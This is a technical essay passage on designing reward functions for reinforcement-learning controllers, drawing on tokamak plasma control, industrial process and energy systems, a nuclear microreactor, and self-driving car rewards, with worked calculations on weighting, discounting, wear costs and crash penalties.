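The best-documented example of combining many measures comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma away from its walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained policies in a simulator and ran them on TCV, a Swiss research tokamak. Each policy set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

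The objectives had different units: the current through the plasma in kiloamperes, the distance in centimetres between the plasma's edge and 32 target points, and various properties of the plasma's shape. The reward function converts the error in each objective into a quality score between 0 and 1. It merges the scores for the 32 points into one, then weights the objectives and combines them into a single number, scaled so that a second of perfect control scores 100 points. If the run breaks an operating limit, the simulation stops and the policy receives a large penalty.

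*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same people, explains how the pieces work. The designer chooses two reference values for each objective, called "good" and "bad". Their conversion amounts to

q = 2 / (1 + 19ᵉ), capped at 1, with e = (error − good) / (bad − good)

An error at the good value or better earns a quality of 1, and an error at the bad value earns 0.1. Beyond that, the quality quickly approaches zero. The combiner is

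R = Σ wᵢqᵢ exp(αqᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αqᵢ)

The weights wᵢ set the importance of each term, and α sets how much the worst term dominates. At α = 0 the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As α becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest quality. Tracey and colleagues call the formula SmoothMax, but *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the version with negative α SmoothMin, which is a clearer name. The lopsided antenna setting from the table would score 0.70 at α = 0, 0.50 at α = −1 and 0.12 at α = −5, while the even setting would stay at 0.60.

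According to Tracey and colleagues, a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve anything but the worst term. It can also lower the reward when a better term improves. At α = −5, two equally weighted qualities of 0.1 and 0.5 combine to 0.148, but if the better one rises to 1, the reward falls to 0.110. This happens to any term that exceeds the combined score by more than 1/|α|, here 0.2, because the exponential shrinks the term's share faster than its quality grows. While the shape is badly off, a policy could therefore gain by letting a well-controlled plasma current drift. It is unknown whether any trained policy has done this, but a geometric mean would avoid the problem.

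### Strict rewards and lenient ones

Tracey and colleagues tested how much the reference values matter in a simple simulated task, where the policy had to keep the plasma's shape unchanged. The original values were 0.005 for good and 0.05 for bad, apparently in metres. Policies trained with them had an average shape error of 0.57 cm. The reward stops rising below 0.5 cm, which may be why they got no closer. When the team changed the good value to zero and the bad value to 2.5 cm, the error fell to 0.20 cm. Tightening the values gradually during training only reduced the error to 0.49 cm. The team suspects that the critic, which estimates future rewards, couldn't adjust quickly enough to a reward that kept changing.

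The second task was harder. The policy had to form a "snowflake" plasma by bringing together two X-points, places where the field that shapes the plasma drops to zero. This time the team varied the reference values for X-point position. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Training | Plasma current error | Shape error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.85% | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm |
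| Original reward, trained longer | 0.50% | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm |
| Original reward, then the strict one | 0.72% | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm |
| Strict reward from the start | 6.14% | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm |

Training with the strict reward alone made even X-point accuracy worse. If an X-point is 5 cm from its target, moving it 1 cm closer raises its quality by about 0.08 under the original reward but only by about 0.01 under the strict one, so the policy gets little guidance early in training. The negative α also makes learning harder, because improving other terms barely raises the combined reward while the X-point term is near zero.

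Tracey and colleagues report that two-stage training cut X-point error by 57% compared with the original policy. The cut is 47% compared with a policy trained for longer, which is the fairer comparison. The longer-trained policy was better on current and shape, but with five runs each, these differences are not statistically significant.

In theory, many choices of reference values should lead to roughly the same best policy. In practice, they give different results because training improves a policy in small steps and can get stuck. A reward has to rank finished policies correctly and also help an untrained policy improve, and a formula can do one of these well and the other badly.

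The original TCV experiments also include a case where leaving measures out did no harm. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only plasma position and current, without specifying a shape, the policy produced a rounder plasma, which doesn't have the vertical instability of a tall one. They recommend specifying as little as possible so that the algorithm can find such solutions. That advice is reasonable for an experiment where physicists inspect every shot afterwards, but riskier for a plant that runs unattended.

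### Fusion rewards since 2025

Other groups have since applied reinforcement learning to larger and newer machines, with quite different rewards. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, followed the TCV approach on a mid-size American tokamak. Their reward combines the plasma's distances from its target shape and position into one number, which is 1 when the shape matches the target and falls to 0 as the shape becomes significantly different from it.

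In one early test, Subbotin and colleagues' policy held the centre of the plasma on target while its outer edge moved much closer to the wall, partly because the plasma was hotter than in training. A score for the centre alone would have missed this. Later policies kept the average deviation from the target shape below 1.2 cm in most cases. The researchers caution that this average doesn't show the error at each point of the edge. The larger errors were at the top of the plasma and near the X-point.

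*Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) scores the same tokamak using a simpler formula, the straight-line distance between the target and actual values of several plasma variables. Like the tilt reward, it squares and adds the errors, so large errors count disproportionately. Its policies ran on a learned model of the plasma, not in the reactor.

The simplest recent reward has just one term. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, had to keep a plasma from drifting up or down. In the 251 discharges they reviewed, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift caused 77% of those. Their reward at each step is

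rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

where Z is the distance from the midplane. Movement towards the middle earns points and movement away loses them. Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the first distance minus the last, whatever happened in between. Discounting makes excursions costly, because the points for coming back arrive later than the loss for leaving and therefore count for less. Training runs also end if the plasma drifts 5 cm.

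Coil effort doesn't appear in this reward, so one might expect the policy to drive the coils hard. In simulation it did the opposite:

| Controller | Accumulated tracking error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Coil voltage (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing PID controller | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Learned policy with integral correction | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

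PID control is PI control with an added response to how fast the error is changing. The linear-quadratic regulator was the only controller with an explicit penalty on effort, and it used the most voltage, though a mismatch between its model and the plant also hurt its performance on this discharge. The learned policy kept the plasma stable in more than ten real discharges. In the seven that Xing and colleagues compared in detail, its typical error was 1 to 5 mm, similar to the PID controller's, and it again used less coil effort. Leaving a measure out of the reward therefore doesn't always make that measure worse, but nothing in this reward guaranteed the lower effort, and a different training run might not have produced it.

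Objectives can also be combined after the reward stage. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites an August 2026 simulation study of EXL-50U by Ding and colleagues on "advantage-level aggregation". An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. Combining objectives at that level would let the algorithm first judge an action on each objective separately.

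### Can one number be enough?

Ibrahim and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether designers should combine measures into one number. "Reward is enough", by David Silver and colleagues, proposes that maximising a single reward in a complex environment could produce abilities such as learning, language and social intelligence. "Scalar reward is not enough", by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, replies that a single number can't capture goals with several aspects, especially ethical ones. It recommends a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each aspect of the task.

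For someone designing a plant controller, the two positions conflict less than the titles suggest. Silver and colleagues make a claim about what a learner could become if it had a suitable reward, but they don't provide that reward. In a sense, a suitable number always exists when there are finitely many possible outcomes and the operator can rank them, because the operator can number them from worst to best.

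No formula can exactly express a strict priority between continuously varying measures as a single number. To put coverage first and quality second, every level of coverage would need its own stretch of the number line for the different levels of quality, and there are more levels of coverage than there are separate stretches. This hardly matters in practice, because sensors have finite resolution. The more serious difficulty is that operators often can't rank outcomes or choose weights until they have seen what is achievable.

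Multi-objective reinforcement learning returns a set of policies instead of one. This set is usually meant to be the Pareto front, which contains each policy that no other policy can beat on one measure without doing worse on another. If three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two measures, all three are on the front. If the controller can also split its time equally between the first and third policies, it averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both measures, so the second policy is no longer on the front. Training one policy for each choice of weights in a weighted sum would find only the first and third policies, whether or not the controller can alternate between them.

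Ibrahim and colleagues credit scalar rewards with needing less computation and being easier to interpret, but training a controller for every combination of weights can still take a lot of computation. With weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 66 combinations for three measures and 3,003 for six. Subbotin and colleagues needed up to a day on a small computing cluster to train one controller, so covering every combination for six measures could take that cluster eight years.

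Kumar and Detroja, in *Gain Scheduled PI controller design using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoid both merging the measures and the large set. They used reinforcement learning to tune a PI controller three times for the same simulated process, each time with a different reward. The version tuned for speed reached 90% of its target in 2.4 seconds but overshot by 36%. The version tuned for low overshoot took 4.6 seconds and overshot by 10%. The third, tuned to settle quickly, fell between the other two on both measures. The final controller switches among the three according to the size of the error, using the fast version far from the target, the low-overshoot version closer to it, and the quick-settling version at the end. It took 3.7 seconds and overshot by 8.5%, less than any of the three alone.

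On a simulated steam turbine, Kumar and Detroja's switching controller overshot by 17%, while an established tuning rule overshot by 44%. But the established rule reached the target in 3.2 seconds rather than 5.5 and had less than half the accumulated error. Kumar and Detroja call their controller's overall response superior and point out that the rule also kept the valve at its limit for a long time. They may well be right for a turbine, but their judgment depends on an unstated weighting of the four measures.

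An operator who receives a set of policies still has to choose one to run, and so weighs the measures against each other after training, when the consequences are visible. The two rounds of Ericsson's trial in Ticino produced a small set of policies without any special algorithm, and Swisscom could compare them without setting a value for w.

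## Tracking, effort and slow wear in factories and power plants

Most control loops in a factory or power plant are much simpler than the control of a plasma. One valve, heater or motor keeps one temperature, flow or concentration at its setpoint. The rewards for such loops tend to follow the same pattern, which Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, write as

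r = performance(e) − β|Δu| − γᵤu²

Here e is the tracking error (the setpoint minus the measurement), u is the control signal, such as a valve opening, and Δu is the change in u since the previous step. The weight γᵤ is unrelated to the discount factor γ.

### What each term protects

The performance term protects the product, because a reactor at the wrong temperature makes material that customers reject. The weight β protects the equipment, because valve seals and gears wear as they move. The weight γᵤ limits energy use and keeps the actuator (the part that moves or heats) away from the end of its range, where it has no power left to respond to a disturbance.

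If the performance term is −e² and β is zero, the reward is the negative of the linear-quadratic regulator's quadratic cost. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same approach to a vibrating beam, penalising the energy of the vibration and the squared control signal. Model predictive control often penalises the squared change in u instead of its squared size, which engineers call move suppression.

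Penalising the size of u can keep a system from reaching its target. Suppose a heater raises a tank's temperature by one degree per unit of u, and the target is 10 degrees above the surroundings. Under the reward −e² − 0.1u², the best constant setting is u = 9.1, so the tank stays 0.9 degrees too cold indefinitely. Designers can avoid this by penalising only changes in u, or by penalising the difference between u and the value that holds the target.

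*HOFLON* takes the first route in a simulated paper machine that switches from one grade of paper to another. Its error is the sum of the squared errors in the sheet's weight, ash content and moisture. The reward penalizes squared changes in four settings: stock flow, filler flow, steam pressure and machine speed. It also increases with any reduction in the error since the last step, and includes a bonus near the target. The bonus is 1 on target but only 0.05 when each of the three scaled errors is 0.1, so it mainly affects the last part of the approach.

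Whether to square the changes depends on how the equipment wears. Ten valve movements of 1% and a single movement of 10% receive the same total penalty under |Δu|. Under (Δu)², the penalty for the single movement is ten times as large, which pushes the policy toward many small corrections. That suits a boiler that is damaged by sudden changes, but it is a poor choice for a valve whose seal wears every time the valve starts to move.

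Garcés and colleagues compared four performance terms on a simulated plant with noisy, delayed and sometimes falsified sensor readings. The policy adjusted either the gains of a PID controller or the weights of a predictive controller.

| Performance term | Formula | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −α\|e\| | Higher lasting error, slower recovery |
| Exponential | −(exp(α\|e\|) − 1) | Good compromise between accuracy and robustness |
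| Progressive | κ(e²ₖ₋₁ − e²ₖ) | Fast convergence, less robust to noise and delay |
| Lyapunov | κ(Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ), with V = e² + λI² | Most stable, best recovery after attacks |

I is the accumulated error, and the last term is named after a method that proves stability by finding a quantity that keeps falling. The ranking comes from one simple simulated plant, so it may not hold elsewhere.

The progressive term can also upset the balance between the error and effort penalties. It has the same form as the EXL-50U plasma reward, but with squared errors, so it too relies on discounting to penalize a lasting error. Over the discounted sum, the term is equivalent to an ordinary penalty of (1 − γ)κe² per step, which is a hundredth of κe² when γ = 0.99. A designer who switches from a plain squared error to this form without changing κ or the effort weights therefore gives effort a hundred times more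 weight relative to the error penalty.

Weights can also change during a run. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to the later, steadier part of a simulated chemical reactor's run, using a factor that rises from 0 to 1. With the published setting, the factor is 0.004 after a tenth of the run and 0.08 halfway through. This makes sense if the aim is a good steady state, but it would give the least weight to start-up, when some equipment is damaged most.

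### Leaving out effort

Learned policies often switch actuators between their extremes, according to *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). Engineers call this bang-bang control. It wears out actuators and works less well in practice than in simulation.

In simulations of their small helicopter rig, Schäfer and colleagues found that a policy rewarded only for tracking applied an average of 21.5 volts, out of a maximum of 24. When they subtracted a quarter of the standard deviation of the scaled voltage over the last second from the reward, the average voltage fell to 4.3 volts, while the average deviation from the target angle hardly changed, from 3.05° to 3.08°. The penalty applied only to fluctuations, so most of the original voltage must have gone into back-and-forth movement that did almost nothing for tracking. A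 policy trained from scratch on the real rig with this penalty reached 3.58° and 3.85 volts after 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours.

Low effort alone proves little. The team's original set-up used only 2.8 volts, but it missed the target by an average of 6.9°.

A nuclear study shows how the same problem can appear or disappear under one reward. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a reactor small enough to fit in a shipping container. Eight rotating drums around its core absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on their angle. The controller turns them once a second, by at most half a degree, to make the reactor's power follow a changing demand. The reward is

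r = 2 − |p − p*|

where p is the power and p* the demand, both as percentages of full power. Training runs stop if the error exceeds 5 points. Without the constant 2, every reward would be zero or negative, and a policy could cut its losses by ending the run early. That incentive returns whenever the error stays above 2 points.

The reward has no effort term. The team trained three kinds of policy with it, all on the same 200-second power profile, and compared them with a PID controller. The table gives the average error in percentage points and the total drum movement:

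| Controller | Error, 200 s test | Movement, 200 s test | Error, 20,000 s test | Movement, 20,000 s test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 92° | 0.006 | 97° |
| One learned speed for all drums | 0.15 | 92° | 0.26 | 97° |
| Eight learned speeds, one policy | 0.13 | 228° | 2.22 | 2,471° |
| Eight copies of a one-drum policy | 0.39 | 95° | 0.19 | 96° |

On the short test, the policy with eight separate speeds had the lowest error and so the highest reward, but it moved the drums two and a half times as much as the PID controller. On the long test, it moved them 25 times as much and also tracked badly. The extra movement is probably because the policy can turn one drum inwards and another outwards without changing the power, and the reward doesn't penalise this. A policy that sets a single speed for all eight drums can't turn them in opposite directions.

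Tunkle and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the reward for the difference in speed between the fastest and slowest drums. The policy learned to keep the drums still when the penalty's weight was large, and a small weight had no effect. At the weight they settled on, movement on the short test fell to 101°, but the policy still didn't learn to move the drums symmetrically. Changing the reward worked less well than changing what the policy could control.

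All of this happened in a simplified simulation that treats the core as a single point. Another nuclear study, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* (2025), more cautiously adds a learned signal to a PID controller, which kept the system stable when the signal disappeared or got stuck at one value. Learned systems have had some use in live power stations, though not nuclear ones. Tunkle and colleagues cite one, trained on historical records, that helped four coal plants burn fuel more efficiently.

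### Paying the controller in money

A tracking reward depends on somebody having already chosen the right setpoint. The paper machine has three targets and four settings, so several combinations will usually produce the same sheet at different speeds and with different amounts of steam. Once the settings stop changing, these combinations all earn the same reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learned building controller that, in simulation, controlled temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy.

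An economic reward scores money directly:

r = value of product − cost of energy − cost of material

Suppose a reactor makes 40 kilograms more per hour at 190 °C than at 180 °C, each kilogram earns €0.50 after materials, and the extra heat costs €12 an hour. (All figures for this reactor, here and in later examples, are invented.) The hotter setting then earns €8 an hour more than the cooler one, but if the price of energy doubles, it earns €4 an hour less. An economic reward changes with the energy price, whereas a tracking reward keeps the reactor at 180 °C until someone changes the setpoint.

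Using prices also avoids many disputes about weights, because the cost of gas and the value of the product are both in euros. But *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators can't directly express reliable supply or equipment wear in money, so those still need weights. In practice, an economic reward usually includes both prices and weights.

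One example is the heating network of the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler makes only heat, and a storage tank lets the factory produce heat when electricity prices make it worthwhile. Every three minutes, the policy selects which units run and whether the tank charges or discharges. The reward subtracts the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance, along with weighted penalties for temperature deviations, for switching units on, for stopping them too soon and for ending a run early. The researchers set the weights using the existing rule-based controller as a reference. Outside the reward, they blocked the policy from stopping a heat and power unit within three hours of starting it, the manufacturer's specified minimum average runtime.

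The team tested the policy for 90 days in simulation and for three days in the real factory:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
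| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Sum of rewards | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned policy improved every measure except runtime, which the team used to measure wear. Mean runtime fell by more than two-thirds, so the units started about three and a half times as often per hour of operation. The reward included wear through the switch-on penalty and maintenance costs, but at the chosen weights, the policy gained more from cheaper and more efficient operation than it lost through the extra starts.

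The results were different in the real factory. The learned policy ran safely, but it cost slightly more than the rules and let the temperature fall further below its target. Runtimes were almost equal, but each unit could complete only about seven runs of that length in three days, too few to judge wear. The two real tests also started from different conditions, so their reward totals are hard to compare.

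Lademann and colleagues noticed that the policy left one heat and power unit off all the time and kept switching the tank between charging and discharging. This steadied the temperature but did not exploit changing electricity prices. They blame missing price and demand forecasts, the reward weights, and a discount factor that undervalues later savings. They found very few other studies that had run reinforcement learning on a real industrial energy system, and their own took place in a research factory without the pressures of commercial production.

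### A repair bill next month

Electricity savings arrive within a day or so, but damage often takes much longer to appear. In the Madrid house, with half-hour steps and γ = 0.99, a cost a month away had a weight of about half a millionth. A controller that acts every five minutes with the same γ has an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of 100 steps, or about 8.3 hours. A cost that arrives after 30 days is 8,640 steps away and has a weight of

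0.99⁸⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁸

A €200,000 repair bill due in a month therefore changes today's return by far less than the computer's rounding error. Making a controller act more often shortens its horizon unless the designer also raises γ.

The microreactor is an extreme case. Tunkle and colleagues used their training software's default settings, which include a discount factor of 0.99. With one action per second, this gives their controller a horizon of about 100 seconds. But xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up over hours, so it could have little effect on the 200-second training runs or the discounted return. On the long test, the PID controller was far more accurate than the learned one.

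Thermal fatigue causes a similar problem. When a boiler heats up quickly, the inside of a thick steel wall gets hotter than the outside, which strains the metal. Thousands of these cycles can crack it. A policy that ramps quickly earns its tracking reward within minutes, but the crack appears years later. Likewise, a policy that uses a valve to control temperature more tightly is rewarded within minutes, years before the valve leaks.

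Discounting can make a policy put off maintenance that would save money. Suppose cleaning a dirty heat exchanger costs €2,000 in lost production today and saves €10 of fuel an hour for the next 30 days, or €7,200 in all. With five-minute steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted saving is only €83, so a policy trained on this return would never clean the exchanger, even with a perfect model of how it gets dirty. Cleaning becomes worthwhile only when γ is above roughly 0.9996.

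### Bringing the damage forward

The most direct remedy is to estimate the wear in each step and subtract its cost from that step's reward. Suppose the reactor's lining costs €200,000 and lasts 20,000 hours at 180 °C but only 10,000 hours at 190 °C. Wear then costs €10 an hour at 180 °C and €20 an hour at 190 °C. The extra €10 outweighs the €8 gained by running hotter, so the policy should stay at 180 °C, whatever the discount factor.

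Engineers commonly use Miner's rule to estimate fatigue. If a part survives 10,000 temperature swings of a certain size, each swing uses up a ten-thousandth of its life, and the penalty is that fraction of the replacement price. A swing isn't complete until the temperature reverses, so the observation has to include the recent high and low points. Without them, the policy lacks the information to predict which action will incur the penalty.

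The charge is only as accurate as the wear model used to set it. If the lining actually lasts 12,000 hours at 190 °C, the hotter setting is better, so a 20% error in the estimated life reverses the decision. Data for checking such estimates are scarce. The scenario data in *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* cover 16 months of the Darmstadt factory minute by minute, including heat loads, electricity demand and energy prices, but not the condition of the machines. A charge for one kind of wear can also shift the load to another part. The factory's wear measure is based on the runtime of the heat and power units, so it would not include wear on the storage tank's pumps and valves from constant switching.

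Designers can instead lengthen the horizon by raising γ. To give a penalty 30 days away half its full weight, a controller with five-minute steps needs γ = 0.99992. The critic then has to estimate the sum of about 12,500 future rewards instead of 100, which makes its estimates noisier and training slower. The training runs also have to be long enough for the damage to occur. Lademann and colleagues trained on seven-day runs to capture daily and weekly patterns, but these are too short to include a monthly repair. A higher γ also does not help if the simulator does not model damage.

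A company that discounts money at 8% a year would use γ = 0.9999993 at this step length, which gives a horizon of 13 years. Designers usually train with γ = 0.99 because it makes learning manageable, and that choice has little to do with how owners value the future.

An average-reward objective maximises the long-run reward per step, without discounting. Replacing the lining every 10,000 hours then costs €20 an hour on average, no matter how far away the next replacement is. Lademann and colleagues consider this promising for plants that run continuously, but say that it remains largely unexplored. Training would still need to include many replacements. A cost that occurs only once also has no effect on the long-run average, because it shrinks to zero per step when spread over an endless run. The plant therefore needs some other protection against damage that the owner can repair once but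 would much rather avoid.

The last option is to value the plant's condition when a training run ends. Garcés and colleagues add a final reward or penalty that depends on the remaining tracking error, and a designer could do the same with remaining equipment life or stored heat. Without such a term, a policy can earn more reward by ending the run with an empty tank and a worn machine. But discounting shrinks the final term. In a seven-day run with five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, its weight in the first decision is less than two billionths, so it mainly affects the last few hours. Removing the discount within the run fixes this, but the designer must still decide how much a half-worn machine is worth, which requires the same wear model as penalizing damage at every step.

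## Pricing accidents and progress in driving

An injured pedestrian has no market price, unlike a new reactor lining in a plant, but the designer of a driving reward usually assigns the injury a value anyway. Most driving rewards are weighted sums, in which the weights on progress and crashes together determine how much progress offsets a crash. Rulebooks avoid assigning such a value.

Knox and colleagues worked out these implied prices for published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. The result was a list of eight faults that a designer can look for in a reward function:

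1. The reward includes guidance on how to drive, and nothing guarantees that the guidance is harmless.
2. People agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
3. The reward accepts more risk than people would.
4. A trained policy keeps doing something undesirable because it raises the score.
5. An outcome that matters is missing from the reward.
6. Two terms measure the same outcome.
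7. The designers tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained policy behaved well.
8. The published description omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run.

Any of the first four means that the reward has a definite problem. Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warnings.

### Crashing or staying parked

A designer can test a reward function by comparing how it scores two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted return of each drive under nine of the ten reward functions, leaving out the tenth because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher than the parked car.

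| Task | Penalty for the crash | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator (2017) | up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, CIRL (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
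| Highway (2019) | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | 500 + 1,000v² | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Town driving with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, end-to-end (2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

In the crowd task, v is the car's speed in metres per second. The paper gives −515.71 for that crash, but its formula yields about −2,342, which also fits the rest of the calculation.

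The crash penalties are small compared with the rewards for progress. The CIRL reward adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h gains 600 points a second. Hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100 points, which the car regains in a sixth of a second at that speed. The 2017 CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues describe it, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress.

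The racing game is a special case because its reward wasn't meant for real roads. None of the other rewards makes crashing the best option either. In each of the seven, completing the trip earns at least about twice as much as crashing halfway, so a policy that can drive safely earns more by doing so. The ranking matters when the policy can't drive safely, for example in thick fog or when it is only half trained. A sensible human driver would then stay at home, but these rewards favour setting off.

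### The break-even rate

Only the intersection and crowd rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. A further test shows how safe driving has to be before it scores better than parking. Suppose a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. If G is the return, driving and parking score the same when

p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

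p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

The trip with the crash adds another half a trip, so the break-even distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + ½) × L for trips of length L.

A simple reward gives +1 per kilometre, 0 for staying parked and −C for a crash. A full trip of L kilometres then earns L, and a crash halfway earns L/2 − C. Driving scores the same as parking when there are C/L − ½ successful trips per crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, this is C kilometres per collision, whatever the length of the trip. With a penalty of 50, a car that crashes every 50 km scores as well as a parked one. (If C is below L/2, even a certain crash scores better than parking.) *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To demand that record,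 the designer would have to set C to 829,000.

The published rewards fell far short of this. The intersection reward breaks even at (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about five successful trips per crash. The trips are only 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 km. The crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk 16–17-year-old by multiplying the rate for American drivers that age by 37. Under the crowd reward, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager before parking scored better. Police records miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, but this can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

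The break-even rate is the highest crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile under the reward. It does not predict how a trained policy will drive, but the crash penalty also affects smaller decisions. At C = 50, an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing is worth taking if it gains more than 50 metres of progress.

In the crowd task, the collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. Knox and colleagues assumed a collision at the car's average speed, about 1.35 metres per second, or walking pace. At 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the break-even distance would be about 45 km. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, object that a fixed penalty treats a minor low-speed collision like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They consider collision speed a practical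 measure of severity, because damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator.

Even the crowd reward can favour a crash if the car has to wait long enough. It subtracts a point every second, and the parked car's total of −120 assumes that the run ends after two minutes. If an obstacle blocked the road indefinitely, waiting for more than about eight minutes would lose more points than the 500 lost by bumping into it very slowly. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem, in which the accumulated penalty for lack of progress exceeds the penalty for a collision.

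Discounting can weaken the crash penalty further. The CIRL policy took ten steps a second and used a discount factor of 0.9. Braking from 60 km/h to a stop at a firm 7 metres per second squared takes about 2.4 seconds, or 24 steps. When the car needs to start braking, the penalty for a collision that far ahead is therefore discounted to 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of its full value.

### Penalties that stop the car from moving

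If the crash penalty C is 829,000, an inexperienced agent that crashes every few hundred metres would soon learn to stay parked and would get no more practice. Designers might therefore argue that only a small penalty will get a car moving.

Knox and colleagues reply that this makes the penalty for a crash depend on how well the current policy drives. A policy that crashes every half kilometre scores higher by staying parked once the penalty C exceeds 0.5, whereas a policy that crashes every 100,000 km scores higher by driving until C reaches 100,000. A penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving is far too small for a good driver. But a crash does the same harm however well the policy drives, so the true reward shouldn't change as the policy improves. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a lower penalty and raising it to its true value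 during training.

They didn't test this schedule. The mixed results of lenient and strict rewards in the tokamak experiments give it only partial support.

### Rewards for good habits

Temporarily lowering a penalty is a form of reward shaping, in which designers change the reward to guide learning. More often, they add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, and two more arguably did. Their rewards penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or using the turn signal, or gave a bonus for overtaking.

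Such habits aren't always right. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The developers of the racing-game policy noticed that their car kept trying to stay in the middle of the track and so missed the best line. Progress and fuel economy can also conflict, but people want both for their own sake, unlike a central position in the lane, so a correctly weighted compromise between them leaves people better off.

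Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. Only two acknowledged it, and none clearly separated the added terms from the true reward. If a policy trained this way crashes often, readers can't easily tell whether it failed to optimize the reward or the reward itself was bad.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and adds this term to the reward at every step:

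F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state, s′ the next one and γ the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, this becomes −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started and so shifts every policy's score equally.

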